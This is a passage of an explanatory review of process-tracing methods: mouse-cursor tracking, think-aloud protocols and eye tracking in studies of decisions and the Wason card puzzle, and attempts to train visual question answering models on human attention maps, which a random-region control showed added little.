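The researchers also dropped the 1.9% of trials in which people had read less than a tenth of the words, and counted a section as read only if the cursor spent at least a second in it.

These filters are similar to the ones researchers apply to eye movements, but they can remove evidence of real thinking. Someone who stops for five seconds over a doubtful claim may be reasoning harder than at any other moment, and the second step would delete that visit. On average, annotators' cursors rested for at least 160 milliseconds, the lower limit, on only 55% of the words in the responses. As in eye tracking, people probably read many of the other words, either in passing or while pointing at a neighboring word.

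In 54% of trials, annotators went back to a section they had already left. They re-read the response they chose in 38.4% of cases, the one they rejected in 25.4% and the prompt in 26.1%. Of those who re-read anything, 74% returned to their chosen response last. De Langis and colleagues suggest that the annotators were checking their choice before submitting it. If so, the last visit came after the decision, as some of the last looks in the snack experiments seem to have done. Annotators presumably also used the cursor to click on their choice. The one-second rule should exclude most movements made only to reach a button, but not a cursor left resting over the chosen text.

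Annotators skipped more words in the response they rejected, mostly toward the end, which suggests that they often judged a response before finishing it. Annotators who agreed with each other were more likely to have re-read something, while those who disagreed were more likely to have gone back and forth between the responses. They also read slightly more slowly, at 338 milliseconds per word compared with 315. These patterns could help developers find unreliable labels, but they don't show that going back and forth makes people less reliable. Some pairs of responses are hard to choose between, which would cause both the hesitation and the disagreement.

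Even a vivid record can be hard to interpret. One prompt asked for interesting flavorings to mix into beef patties. One response suggested a teriyaki marinade or a Cajun mix, and the other included an irrelevant claim that mayonnaise is used as a weapon. The annotator lingered on that claim and then chose the response containing it. The claim obviously held the annotator's attention, but the record doesn't show whether it amused them, confused them or affected their choice.

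The blur may also have changed how people read. Their speed works out at roughly 180 to 190 words a minute, slower than even the slow readers in the study by Rayner and colleagues, though the figure may include re-reading. In a pilot study, 20 of 68 participants mentioned the mouse tracking. Seven disliked it, mainly because it slowed them down, and eight liked it, some because they felt more focused. That extra focus is a sign that they weren't reading as usual, even if a developer might welcome it.

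De Langis and colleagues had no comparison group that judged the same items in unblurred text. Their annotators agreed with the original dataset's labels 59% of the time, and the dataset's creators had reported 63% agreement with their own annotators. The blur therefore probably didn't change people's choices drastically, but this comparison can't show whether it changed how people made those choices.

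### The path toward an answer

Methods like Mouselab record how people gather information. According to *Movement tracking of psychological processes*, tracking the hand as it moves toward an answer is meant to show how they combine that information and form a preference. Spivey, Grosjean and Knoblich (2005), in *Continuous attraction toward phonological competitors*, used hand tracking to study how people recognize spoken words.

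Forty-two students at Cornell University each clicked a box at the bottom of a screen, and two pictures appeared in the upper corners. Half a second later, a recorded voice named one of the pictures, and the student clicked that picture. The two names began with the same sounds in some trials, such as "candle" and "candy", and with different sounds in others, such as "candle" and "jacket".

Earlier studies had found that people sometimes glance at the candle when asked to pick up the candy. On any one trial, though, the eyes either jump to the wrong picture or don't. Researchers see a gradual shift from one picture to the other only when they average many trials, so the underlying process could still be all-or-nothing. People can redirect an arm in mid-movement, so Spivey and colleagues expected arm movements to show weaker attraction to the wrong picture than eye movements could.

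When the names sounded alike, students took longer to move to the right picture (1,477 milliseconds versus 1,360), and the cursor traveled farther (30.4 centimeters versus 26.7). On average, it also stayed midway between the pictures for longer before turning. Spivey and colleagues concluded that both words become partly active while someone is hearing the first sounds, and that both influence the hand's movement until the listener hears enough to tell which word was spoken.

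Researchers measure the bend in several ways. Spivey's group used the area between the cursor's path and a straight line from start to finish. Others use the average or maximum distance from that line, or count how often the cursor crosses the middle of the screen. Before averaging the paths, they usually flip them so that they all end on the same side, and divide each one into 101 equal time steps, as *The temporal development of memory processes in source monitoring* describes. The equal steps make fast and slow movements comparable but discard their real timing. A pause of 200 milliseconds takes up 20% of a one-second movement but 10% of a two-second one.

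*Doing Psychological Science by Hand* argues that cursor tracking can reveal the component processes of a decision and their timing to the millisecond. A response time shows only that one decision took longer than another, whereas a cursor path can show when the hand turned. However, *Using mouse cursor tracking to investigate online cognition* points out that interpreting the path requires a reverse inference. Even if competition between two answers bends the path, other things could bend it too.

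### A curve that nobody drew

One of these other causes is averaging. Suppose the candle is 10 centimeters right of the middle of the screen and the candy 10 centimeters left. In seven of ten invented trials, the cursor goes straight to the candle. In the other three, it heads for the candy, then turns sharply and goes to the candle. The table shows how far right of the middle the cursor is at each stage, with negative numbers for the candy's side.

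| Share of movement time | Seven straight paths | Early reversal | Middle reversal | Late reversal | Average of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 2 | −2 | −2.5 | −2 | 0.75 |
| 40% | 4 | 1 | −5 | −4 | 2 |
| 60% | 6 | 4 | 0 | −6 | 4 |
| 80% | 8 | 7 | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

In seven of the trials the candy had no effect on the path, and in the other three the person set off for the wrong picture and then changed their mind. The average of these paths is a smooth curve on the candle's side, which makes it look as if the candy had a slight effect every time. This matters because some theories hold that answers compete continuously in every decision, which predicts many gently curved paths. Others hold that people sometimes make a quick first choice and then overrule it, which predicts a mixture of straight paths and sharp turns. The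 averages could look the same in both cases.

Spivey and colleagues anticipated this problem. If some trials contained reversals and the rest didn't, the amount of curvature should fall into two groups. They checked this with a standard statistic, the bimodality coefficient, which for a large sample is roughly

b = (skewness² + 1) / (kurtosis + 3).

Skewness measures how lopsided a distribution is. Kurtosis measures how sharp its peak is and how long its tails are, and is 0 for a normal distribution. Values of b above 0.555 suggest two groups. b was 0.381 for the trials with similar names and 0.366 for the others, so there was no sign of two groups in either.

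This test can miss a small group of reversals, though. Suppose curvature follows a normal distribution in 90% of trials, and in the other 10% it follows one of the same width centered three standard deviations higher. These are two distinct kinds of trial, but b is only about 0.41. In a more convincing check, the group adjusted for differences in average and spread and found that the distribution of curvature had almost exactly the same shape whether or not the names sounded alike. Extra reversals in the trials with similar names should have changed that shape. Still, students clicked on the wrong picture in 8.9% of the trials with similar names, and the researchers excluded these errors from the analysis. Since students sometimes went all the way to the wrong picture, they probably also sometimes started toward it and turned back before clicking.

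*Pushing forward in embodied cognition* raises a different objection, that a bend is evidence of attraction only if the cursor enters the wrong half of the screen. Otherwise, people may just have decided later. The word "candle" takes longer to tell apart from "candy" than from "jacket", so a student whose hand is already moving upward will get farther before finding out which way to turn. The path up the middle would then be longer even if the candy did not attract the hand at all. In a 2009 commentary on the candle result, *Trajectories emerging from discrete versus continuous processing models in phonological competitor tasks*, van der Wel and colleagues likewise argued that the result need not come from continuous processing of speech. Spivey, Dale and colleagues replied in *Do Curved Reaching Movements Emerge From Competing Perceptions?*

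Many researchers now examine individual cursor paths before averaging them. Schulte-Mecklenbeck and colleagues (2019), in *Mouse-tracking: Detecting types in movement trajectories*, recommend sorting paths into clusters of similar shape, because the average can suggest a different mental process than the individual trials do. *Disentangling decision errors from action execution in mouse-tracking studies* is about a related distinction, between choosing the wrong direction at first and carrying out a movement in a particular way.

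An average path can also hide differences between people. In one experiment in *Joint Simon effect in movement trajectories*, the average path ran straight to the response box because most participants moved in a straight line. But some moved upward first and then curved across, and the researchers suspected that they were using a different strategy.

### Starting rules and cursor settings

How much a path reveals also depends on when people start moving. In pilot studies for the candle experiment, the pictures and the word began together, and students sometimes waited for the whole word before they moved. Someone who waits may go straight to the right picture even after a hard decision, because they made the decision before moving. Spivey and colleagues therefore delayed the word by half a second. Students then began moving after about 345 milliseconds, before they had heard anything, and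 had to choose a direction while moving. The delay let the path reflect the decision, but it also created the upward movement that makes a late turn look like attraction.

Cursor speed can also affect how much hesitation a recording shows. At a fast setting, a flick of the wrist carries the cursor across the screen, which leaves little time to record a change of direction. At a slow setting, people have to move the mouse further and have more time to correct their path, though the extra effort might also encourage them to decide before they start. *Using mouse cursor tracking to investigate online cognition* surveyed how studies handle cursor speed, sampling rate and practice, after experiments had shown that design choices affect several of the usual measures. Two laboratories using different settings could therefore find different amounts of hesitation in people who were equally undecided.

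In the candle experiment, when the correct picture was on the right, similar names shifted the average path sideways from the 9th time step to the 92nd. When it was on the left, the shift was statistically detectable only from the 70th to the 81st. Spivey and colleagues suggest that the mechanics of the right arm and the position of the mouse beside the keyboard caused this difference. The picture's position is unlikely to affect how hard it is to tell "candle" from "candy".

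## Thinking aloud, and a reasoning puzzle recorded three ways

A cursor path can show that someone wavered between two answers, but not what they were thinking. To find that out, psychologists ask people to think aloud, saying their thoughts as they work. What people say often includes reasons. But they may leave thoughts out (omission), give reasons that played no part in their thinking (invention), or think differently because they are talking (reactivity).

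Researchers need a different test for each problem. They can detect reactivity by comparing people who think aloud with a group that works in silence, but to find omissions they need a second record, such as gaze. To catch invention, they usually have to control what influenced a choice and then see whether people mention it.

### Three levels of talking

In 1980, the psychologists K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon published a theory of when spoken reports can be trusted. *Relevance and Rationalisation in the Wason Selection Task* (Lucas, 2007) explains that, in this theory, people can report what is in their short-term memory, which holds whatever they are attending to, but not the processes that put it there. The shopper could say "three cents a gram" when she reaches that figure, but she couldn't say how it came to her.

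Ericsson and Simon distinguished three levels of talking:

- **Level 1** is saying thoughts that are already in words. If the shopper is silently repeating "four dollars for a hundred grams", she only has to say it out loud.
- **Level 2** is putting other kinds of thoughts into words, such as a mental picture of the jar in her cupboard. This slows her down, but she should still have the same thoughts in the same order.
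- **Level 3** is explaining. If someone asks why she prefers B, she has to connect her present thoughts to earlier ones and look for reasons, so she may think of things that would not otherwise have occurred to her.

Researchers who follow the theory therefore record people during the task rather than afterward, ask them to voice their thoughts rather than explain them, and interpret what they say themselves. Lucas showed participants a video of someone thinking aloud while rebuilding a puzzle, then told them to say whatever came into their heads. If they fell silent for long, Lucas gently prompted them to keep talking.

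### How much talking changes performance

*Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?* (Fox, Ericsson and Best, 2011) combined 94 studies, with nearly 3,500 participants, that compared people doing a task in silence with people who talked while doing it. The correlation between thinking aloud and performance was −.03, statistically indistinguishable from no effect, but people who had to describe or explain their thoughts did better than the silent groups. All kinds of talking tended to make tasks take longer. These results are close to what Ericsson and Simon predicted.

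For a researcher studying how people normally think, an improvement is as much a problem as a decline, because the people who explained themselves must have done something they would not have done in silence. Teachers can use the same effect, since students who are prompted to explain material to themselves learn about half a standard deviation more on average. Explaining can also change what people choose, because they may look for the option with the best reasons instead of the one they like best.

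An average effect near zero could result from effects that cancel out. In *10 Key Takeaways from the Latest Research on Thinking Aloud*, the usability research firm MeasuringU reviewed studies in which people used websites with and without thinking aloud. Talking made tasks take about 20% longer, but in most studies it had a negligible effect on whether people completed them. However, the silent group's completion rate was 24 percentage points higher in one study and 23 points lower in another. These differences might be due to chance, but talking might also help with some tasks and hinder others.

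Thinking aloud may impair performance on some tasks, and the best-known candidates are insight problems, which people tend to solve suddenly. One example is working out why a coin stamped "544 B.C." must be a fake. Schooler, Ohlsson and Brooks reported in 1993 that thinking aloud made people solve fewer insight problems but didn't affect their performance on problems they could solve step by step. They suggested that insight depends on processes people can't put into words, and that talking interferes with these processes, an effect called verbal overshadowing.

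Later results are mixed. Fleck and Weisberg (2004) found no such effect on a classic insight problem. Gilhooly, Fioratou and Henretty (2010) gave 80 people both insight problems and ordinary ones, some verbal and some spatial. Talking did more harm on spatial problems than on verbal ones, but no more on insight problems than on ordinary ones. The harm may therefore come from translating pictures into words, which is Level 2 talking. Ericsson and Simon expected this to slow people down without changing their thoughts, but slower work also means fewer problems solved when time is short.

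The evidence for verbal overshadowing is firmer in memory for faces. In 2014, more than 20 laboratories repeated an experiment in which people watched a video of a robbery and later tried to pick the robber out of a lineup. Those who wrote a description of the robber shortly before the lineup were about 16 percentage points less likely to identify him. But writing a detailed description differs from thinking aloud. Ericsson (2002) uses this difference to reconcile verbal overshadowing with the theory, contrasting the procedures that produce overshadowing with ones that let people express their thoughts freely.

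### What people leave out and what they make up

People who think aloud are silent much of the time. In 27 recordings analyzed for MeasuringU's *Does Thinking Aloud Reduce the Evaluator Effect?*, people spoke for only about a third of their time on the task. They may have had nothing to report during some of the silences, for example while waiting for a page to load, but a transcript can't show which ones.

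Invented reasons are a more serious problem because they look like evidence. In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people have little or no access to the processes behind their behavior and, when asked for reasons, give whatever explanation seems plausible. In one of their studies, shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of stockings was the best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position, and when asked about it, nearly everyone denied that it had affected their choice.

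Ericsson and Simon could accept this result, because the shoppers explained their choice afterwards instead of saying what they were thinking as they made it. The position of the stockings may never have entered their short-term memory. If so, a transcript of them thinking aloud would have recorded their conscious thoughts accurately but would not have shown how the position affected their choice.

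People describe their reasoning more accurately when asked about things they knowingly weighed. Morris and colleagues compared how much weight people said they gave to each feature of the options with the weights implied by their choices. The stated and implied weights agreed better than Nisbett and Wilson's argument would suggest. Both findings could be right, since the coffee shopper may know that she cares more about price than about packaging, but not that she tends to pick the jar on the right. People might also get the weights partly right by noticing what they had been choosing.

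Choice blindness experiments seem to show even more clearly that people invent reasons. In the first, published in 2005, people chose the more attractive of two photographed faces. The experimenter sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph, then asked why they had chosen it. They pointed out the swap only 13% of the time, and otherwise gave reasons for a choice they had not made. Many psychologists took this to mean that people had lost track of what they wanted.

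In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) tested whether people were noticing the swaps but not mentioning them. They had 41 people choose between color photographs on a computer. In 8 of 30 trials, the computer swapped the chosen picture for the other one. Participants looked at the picture they were then shown for five seconds before explaining their choice, while an eye tracker measured their pupils, which widen with surprise. Afterward, the researchers revealed the trick and asked participants to pick out the swapped pairs from a sheet showing all 30.

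Participants mentioned 56% of the swaps at the time. They later picked out 83% of the swaps they had not mentioned, and rarely picked a pair that had not been swapped. Their pupils widened more after swaps than after ordinary trials, whether or not they mentioned the swap. Ten people never mentioned a swap, and nine of them said they had thought the swaps were part of the experiment.

A second experiment, with 23 people and black-and-white photographs of women's faces, gave weaker evidence. Participants picked out only 29% of the swaps they had not mentioned. Their pupils also widened after swaps they neither mentioned nor picked out later. They may have noticed these swaps and then forgotten which faces were involved. But pupils also widen with mental effort, and an earlier study that found the same response attributed it to effort without awareness. The memory test also has a weakness,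 because someone who remembered explaining a picture they didn't much like could have worked out that it had been swapped. Grassi and colleagues also note that their results may not fully apply to sleight-of-hand experiments, because people may trust a photograph in their hand more than a computer.

If many people do notice the swaps, choice blindness is weaker evidence that they don't know what they chose, but it is still evidence that they invent reasons. Of the ten people who never mentioned a swap, eight said they had given reasons for choosing the wrong picture. People can therefore give fluent reasons for a choice they know they didn't make. This matters to anyone who treats explanations as records of thought, including developers who train models on them.

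### Wason's four cards

Psychologists have used cursor, gaze and think-aloud records to study how people reason about a puzzle that Peter Wason introduced in 1966. Four cards each have a letter on one side and a number on the other. The sides facing up show A, J, 3 and 7. The rule is "If A then 3", so any card with an A on one side must have a 3 on the other. Participants have to say which cards they need to turn over to find out whether the rule is true.

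The answer is A and 7, because only a card with an A and a number other than 3 would break the rule. Turning over the 3 can't help, because the rule allows other letters to go with a 3. Most people choose A and 3, or A alone.

One explanation is matching bias, the tendency to pick the cards that the rule mentions. In one of Lucas's experiments, only 16% of students chose the 7 when the rule was "If E then 5". When the rule was "If E then not 5", the 5 could break it, and 65% of the same students chose that card. The logic is the same in both cases, but with "not" in the rule, the cards it mentions are the right ones to pick.

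Wason and Jonathan Evans found in 1975 that people's explanations changed along with their choices. With the "not" rule, people correctly explained that they were looking for a card that would prove the rule false, but with the ordinary rule they said they were looking for one that would prove it true. Someone who understood the value of disproof should have used it both times. Wason and Evans concluded that people pick the cards through an unconscious matching process and then make up reasons to fit their choices.

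### From cursor to gaze

Evans later developed this idea into the heuristic-analytic theory. In this theory, some cards immediately seem relevant, and conscious thinking mostly serves to justify choosing them. If so, people should spend longer thinking about the cards they choose. Evans (1996), in *Deciding before you think*, tested this by having people point a mouse at whichever card they were considering and click on the ones they wanted to turn over. The cursor stayed longer on chosen cards than on rejected ones, by as much as 13 seconds. Evans argued that if people had been working out the consequences of turning each card, they would have spent equally long on all four.

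That argument holds only if every card takes equally long to work through, which seems unlikely. People can dismiss the J quickly, because the rule doesn't apply to cards with a J, but they have to consider what might be on the back of the A. Longer thinking about chosen cards would therefore be consistent with honest reasoning as well as rationalization.

Roberts (1998), in *Inspection Times and the Selection Task*, questioned whether the cursor measured thinking. People could look at a card and reject it before the mouse reached it. They could also forget to move the mouse while thinking about a different card. Since they clicked only the cards they wanted, any hesitation before clicking would add time only to those cards.

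Roberts ran five experiments to test these objections. Roberts first replicated the original result, then covered the cards so that people could see only the one they were pointing at, much as in Mouselab. The difference shrank. It also shrank when people had to answer yes or no for every card. With both changes, it disappeared. When people instead had to mark the cards they did not want, the cursor stayed longer on the rejected cards.

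Evans replied that these results showed a problem with the mouse method rather than with the theory. Ball, Lucas and colleagues therefore used an eye tracker instead in *Inspection times and the selection task* (2003). Lucas's thesis describes three such experiments in detail and adds a fourth. In each, students solved four versions of the puzzle, with "not" in different places in the rule. The table shows the average time they spent looking at each card.

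| Experiment | How students answered | Chosen cards | Rejected cards | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pointed at the cards they wanted | 2.16 s | 0.90 s | 1.26 s |
| 2 | Pressed a button when ready, then pointed | 5.33 s | 3.34 s | 1.99 s |
| 3 | Pointed to "yes" or "no" for every card | 2.74 s | 2.10 s | 0.64 s |
| 4 | As in 3, but memorized the rule first | 3.31 s | 2.92 s | 0.39 s |

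In all four experiments, students looked longer at the cards they chose, though the difference was far below 13 seconds. Pointing can't explain all of the difference, because it usually took about half a second in the first experiment, and the second experiment counted only the time before students pressed the button.

The evidence is weaker when people who chose a particular card are compared with people who rejected the same card. Those who chose the card had looked at it longer for 15 of 16 cards in the first experiment and 13 of 16 in the second, but for only 9 of 16 in the third and 6 of 14 in the fourth. The last two results could easily be due to chance. Part of the difference in the table may therefore arise because some cards attract both looks and choices. This can't explain the whole difference, because even among the cards mentioned in the rule, students in the third experiment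 looked about half a second longer at the ones they chose.

The fourth experiment was meant to find out why the differences were so small. Students in the earlier experiments had often looked back at the rule, perhaps while justifying their choices. If so, hiding the rule should have made them look at the cards instead and increased the difference, but the difference was smaller than in any earlier experiment. Lucas concluded that people rationalize very quickly. The students might also have been thinking about one card while looking at another, or at nothing in particular, especially since they had memorized the rule.

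Lucas argues that eye tracking removes all three of Roberts's problems, but people could still have rejected some cards without looking at them, because they can read a single letter out of the corner of their eye. In the first experiment, the students who rejected J looked at it for a third of a second on average, so some of them may never have looked at it.

### Adding speech

Lucas and Ball (2005), in *Think-Aloud Protocols and the Selection Task*, used the same puzzle to find out what people think about when they consider a card. According to Lucas's thesis, thirty students thought aloud while solving the puzzle, and two people independently counted each student's references to the visible and hidden sides of each card. They left out references made while students announced their final choices, because these would have inflated the counts for the chosen cards.

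On average, students referred to the visible side of a card 1.52 times if they chose it and 0.46 times if they rejected it. They referred to the hidden side 0.98 times for chosen cards and 0.16 times for rejected ones. Of their references to hidden sides, 64% were to the letter or number mentioned in the rule, as in "there could be a 3 on the back", and 35% were to its absence, as in "there might not be a 3". They hardly ever named any other letter or number. Lucas and Ball's second experiment, in which students had to decide about every card, supported the same predictions.

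Thinking aloud doesn't seem to have made people much better at the puzzle. For the rule "If A then 3", 90% of the students who thought aloud chose A, 60% chose 3 and 10% chose 7. All three figures are within the range of the four silent eye-tracking experiments. This is only a rough check of whether thinking aloud changed how students reasoned, since the groups took part in separate experiments and students could have reached the same answers by reasoning differently.

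Chosen cards got more attention than rejected ones in both speech and gaze, but the difference was larger in speech. Students referred to the hidden sides of chosen cards six times as often as those of rejected cards, whereas participants in the eye-tracking experiments looked at chosen cards at most about two and a half times as long. This could be because someone who glances at J and dismisses it adds a fixation to the gaze log but may not mention the card aloud. Gaze can also make the difference look smaller because people's eyes have to rest somewhere, even when they aren't thinking about the card in front of them.

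Lucas interprets the references to hidden sides mainly as rationalization, because students who thought about the back of a card still tended to choose it. But the same pattern would appear if thinking about the back persuaded them to choose the card. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need to know when each student decided, and none of the three records shows that. The snack experiments left the same question open.

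### What the reanalysis changed

Evans and Ball (2010), in *Do people reason on the Wason selection task?*, reanalysed the eye-tracking data from 2003, comparing only the cards mentioned in the rule. People looked at these cards for about the same length of time, but how often they chose each card depended strongly on its logical role. If people were thinking only to justify choices already determined by attention, they should have chosen these cards about equally often.

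Lucas's figures illustrate the pattern. With the rule "If A then 3", the A card is worth turning over. With "If not S then 9", the S card can be ignored even though the rule mentions S, because the rule applies only to cards without an S. The table compares these two kinds of letter card, each averaged over the two rules that produce it.

| Experiment | Looking time, letter worth turning | Chosen | Looking time, letter to ignore | Chosen |
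|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 s | 79% | 1.7 s | 29% |
| 2 | 4.4 s | 85% | 5.3 s | 23% |
| 3 | 2.8 s | 90% | 2.5 s | 39% |

The pattern also appears within a single rule. This matters because the two kinds of card come from different rules, and people may look longer at every card when the rule starts with "if not". In the first experiment, students solving "If not S then 9" looked at the S for 1.5 seconds and the other letter for 1.4 seconds. They chose the S 24% of the time and the other letter, which was worth turning over, 53% of the time.

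Evans and Ball concluded that attention is necessary but not sufficient for choosing a card, and that reasoning does affect what people choose. This was a significant change for Evans, whose 1996 paper had used looking times as evidence that people decide before they think. Defenders of the older theory can't explain the choices by arguing that the word "if" unconsciously draws people to the letter that makes the first part of the rule true. In that theory, such cues work by directing attention, and these cards got about equal attention. Something that happened after people attended to the cards must have led them to choose some more often than others.

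An experiment without gaze data supports the same conclusion. Roberts and Newton (2001) gave people only two seconds to decide about each card. On some versions of the rule, this made them more likely to choose the number the rule mentioned. People with more time must sometimes have overruled their first impulse, so their thinking did more than justify it.

All three records show that people give more attention to the cards they choose. The cursor record still showed this after Roberts and Newton improved the mouse method, with a difference of about 0.3 seconds. The 13-second differences did not hold up, and neither did the inference that people think about a card only after choosing it. Longer looks and extra remarks can accompany either reasoning or rationalization. Evans and Ball made progress by comparing cards that people looked at similarly but that had different logical roles, which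 a recording of one person solving one puzzle would not have allowed.

### Recording gaze and speech together

Ball and colleagues recorded the gaze of one group of students, and Lucas and Ball recorded the speech of another, so nobody could check whether a student's remarks matched where that student had looked. Recording gaze and speech together would allow this check, but talking might change where people look. For example, someone describing a card may keep looking at it until they finish the sentence.

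Benz, Taha and Vorholzer (2026), in *Data evaluation processes of different-sized datasets*, designed a study with this problem in mind. Twenty physics students each examined two graphs from an experiment in which a motor dragged an object over a rough surface. One graph had 10 measurements per second and the other 50. The students had to decide whether the object was sliding, sticking or doing both during a particular fifth of a second. Each student thought aloud for one graph and worked silently on the other, while an eye tracker recorded their gaze throughout.

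Benz and colleagues sorted the fixations by the part of the graph they fell on, such as a single point or a trend, and compared the two conditions. They found no significant difference for the force measurements (p = 0.76) or the position measurements (p = 0.34). This is mildly reassuring, but they caution that with so few students they could have missed a real effect. Talking could also have changed the order in which students looked at the parts of the graph, which this comparison would not detect.

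Benz and colleagues also compared what students looked at, said and later wrote. On average, 60% of fixations were on the force measurements, but only 41.7% of spoken references and 38% of written ones were about force. The researchers interpret this as filtering, in which students mention only some of what they see and write down even less.

However, each of these figures is a share of a different record. Students could talk about the motor or measurement error, but they couldn't fixate on either in the graph. Even if a student mentioned every force measurement they looked at, talking about the motor as well would make force a smaller share of their speech than of their fixations. Better evidence that students left things out when thinking aloud is that they sometimes looked at relevant parts of the graph and never mentioned them, though a fixation alone doesn't show that they took those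 parts in.

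## Models trained to attend where people attend, and the random-cue test

Since the mid-2010s, AI researchers have trained models on records of where people look or point, hoping that the models will answer better if they rely on the same parts of an image or text as people do. Several experiments reported gains, but a gain doesn't show that the model learned anything from people, because extra training can help for other reasons. To check this, researchers can use a shuffled-trace control, which trains a second model on random or mismatched records. If the second model improves as much as the first, the content of the real records made no difference.

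A clear example comes from visual question answering, the task of answering questions about pictures. The systems in these experiments did only that task and chose from a fixed list of answers. General vision-language models have since replaced them. Researchers now train those models on gaze recorded while people reason, and one 2026 study included a shuffled-gaze comparison.

### Uncovering a blurred picture

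In *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering* (2016), Das, Agrawal and colleagues wanted to know which parts of a picture people use to answer a question. Eye tracking is expensive on a large scale, so they had about 800 online workers use a cursor instead. Each worker saw a question and a blurred photograph, and rubbed the cursor over the parts they wanted to sharpen. The dataset, VQA-HAT (for "human attention"), covers nearly 60,000 questions.

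Das and colleagues tried three versions of the task. In the first, workers had to find the answer themselves, and they often stopped too soon. Asked how many players were in a picture, someone might uncover two, answer "two" and miss a third. In the second version, workers saw the correct answer and sharpened just enough of the picture for someone else to answer the question. The third version also showed them the original picture. A new group then answered the questions using the partly sharpened pictures. They got 75.2% right with pictures from the first version, 78.7% with the second and 71.2% with the third, compared with 80.0% for the originals. The researchers therefore used the second version.

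A VQA-HAT map thus shows what someone who already knew the answer chose to reveal to somebody else, not where they looked or how they would have found the answer. It also omits anything they could make out in the blurred picture, much as a gaze log omits peripheral vision.

*VQA-MHUG* (Sood, Kögel and colleagues, 2021) later recorded people's gaze on some of the same pictures. The cursor maps correlated at 0.61 with these gaze maps, whereas different people's gaze maps correlated at 0.77 with each other. On another set of pictures, the cursor maps correlated at 0.71 with gaze maps from *AiR* (2020), an eye-tracking dataset for visual question answering. The cursor maps are therefore a rough substitute for gaze and seem to mark too large an area as relevant.

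Das and colleagues also compared their maps with the attention weights of existing models, which set how much each part of the picture contributes to the answer. The best model's weights had a correlation of 0.26 with the human maps, compared with 0.62 between people. A blob in the middle of the picture scored higher than the model, at 0.46, probably because people tend to ask about things near the center. So, as with Kliegl's simulated readers, these correlations should not be judged against a baseline of zero.

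### Ranking regions as people did

Visual question answering models often answered without using the picture. For example, a model might answer "yellow" when asked the color of green bananas, because that was the usual answer in training. Researchers built a test called VQA-CP to expose this problem. The common answers differ between training and testing, so the usual answer to "What sport…?" might be "tennis" in training but "volleyball" in the test.

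Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Taking a HINT*, used the VQA-HAT maps to make a model rely more on the picture. Their method, called HINT, works as follows:

1. An object detector divides the picture into regions, and each region gets a human importance score. This is the average amount of sharpening inside the region, divided by the sum of the averages inside and outside it. If those averages are 0.6 and 0.2, the score is 0.75.
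2. The researchers calculate how sensitive the model's score for the correct answer is to small changes in each region.
3. Training penalizes the model for every pair of regions that it ranks in the opposite order to people. It also keeps the usual penalty for wrong answers.

With human attention maps for about 6% of the data, accuracy rose from 39.5% to 46.7% on VQA-CP and from 62.9% to 63.4% on the standard test, where answer patterns don't shift between training and testing.

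Selvaraju and colleagues also tried the more obvious method, training the model's attention weights to match the human maps. This didn't help on VQA-CP, where accuracy was 39.4%. A model can attend to a region without using it, like the radiologists who looked straight at a nodule and missed it. When the researchers hid regions one at a time, the effect on the answer correlated only 0.10 with the attention weights, compared with 0.48 for the sensitivity measure in HINT.

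### Random regions did just as well

In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) tested whether HINT's gain depended on the human maps. They repeated the training with the human scores reversed, so that the model learned to favor the regions people had ignored. They also tried random scores, either fixed throughout or redrawn for every pass through the data. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on VQA-CP, averaged over five runs.

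| Regions the model learned to favor | Training questions | Test questions | Yes/no test questions | Other test questions, except counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 84.0 | 40.1 | 41.1 | 47.2 |
| Those people uncovered | 73.9 | 48.2 | 65.2 | 47.5 |
| Those people ignored | 71.2 | 48.0 | 67.2 | 47.1 |
| Random, same throughout | 72.0 | 48.1 | 66.9 | 46.9 |
| Random, redrawn every pass | 71.9 | 48.1 | 67.1 | 46.9 |

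All four kinds of training raised test accuracy by about 8 points, and the differences among them were not statistically significant. The model trained on human maps and the models trained on wrong ones also tended to get the same questions right, agreeing on 90 to 92% of them. A second method, which took its important regions from people's written explanations, did no better with the human regions (49.1% accuracy) than with irrelevant or random ones (49.1% to 49.2%).

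Shrestha and colleagues attribute the gains to regularization, meaning anything in training that stops a model from fitting its training data too closely. In VQA-CP, "no" is more common than "yes" in the training data, but "yes" is more common in the test data. A model that has learned to default to "no" will do badly on the test, and anything that weakens this habit will raise its accuracy, even if the model uses the picture no more than before. The table fits this explanation, because nearly all the improvement came from yes/no questions, and accuracy on the training questions fell.

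To test the explanation, the researchers dropped the regions and penalized the model for giving a high score to any answer, right or wrong. Applying this penalty to 1% of the training data brought test accuracy to 48.9%, slightly higher than HINT with human maps. On the standard test, where the answer patterns learned in training still hold, training on the examples that had human maps lowered accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3%. Selvaraju and colleagues had found a small gain on that test, but they had also kept training on the answers to all the other questions.

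The model trained on the human maps relied more than the other versions did on the regions people had uncovered. Even so, only 30% of its correct answers depended most on one of the three most relevant regions. The model had learned a little about where people attended, but this didn't account for its higher accuracy.

### Two replies

In *VisFIS*, Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022) argued that better training methods could make use of human maps. They trained the model to match people's importance scores, but also to answer correctly when given only the important regions, to have low confidence when given only the unimportant ones, and to give the unimportant ones little weight when given both.

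They tested this method, VisFIS, on VQA-HAT questions with shifted answer patterns. They left out yes/no questions so that the model couldn't gain just by saying "no" less often. The original model got 28.8% right and HINT's approach 27.4%, which supports Shrestha's explanation of the earlier gain. VisFIS got 31.2% with human maps but only 27.5% with random ones, so its gain depended on what the maps contained.

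The model did worse with random maps than with no maps, so comparing real maps with random ones overstates how much the real ones help. A fairer comparison is with a model trained to answer with random parts of the picture hidden, which needs no human data. That model scored 29.3%, so the human maps added about 2 points.

Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, argued that the earlier tests were also unfair because the models saw only what an object detector had found, and the detector often missed or misidentified things. In the GQA dataset, only 30% of the training questions came with all the relevant objects, and a model can't learn to rely on an object that is missing from its input. Reich and Schultz added the missing objects during training and tested the model on questions for which the detector had found everything. On questions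 whose answer patterns differed from those in training, the gain from VisFIS rose from 0.9 points to 6.3.

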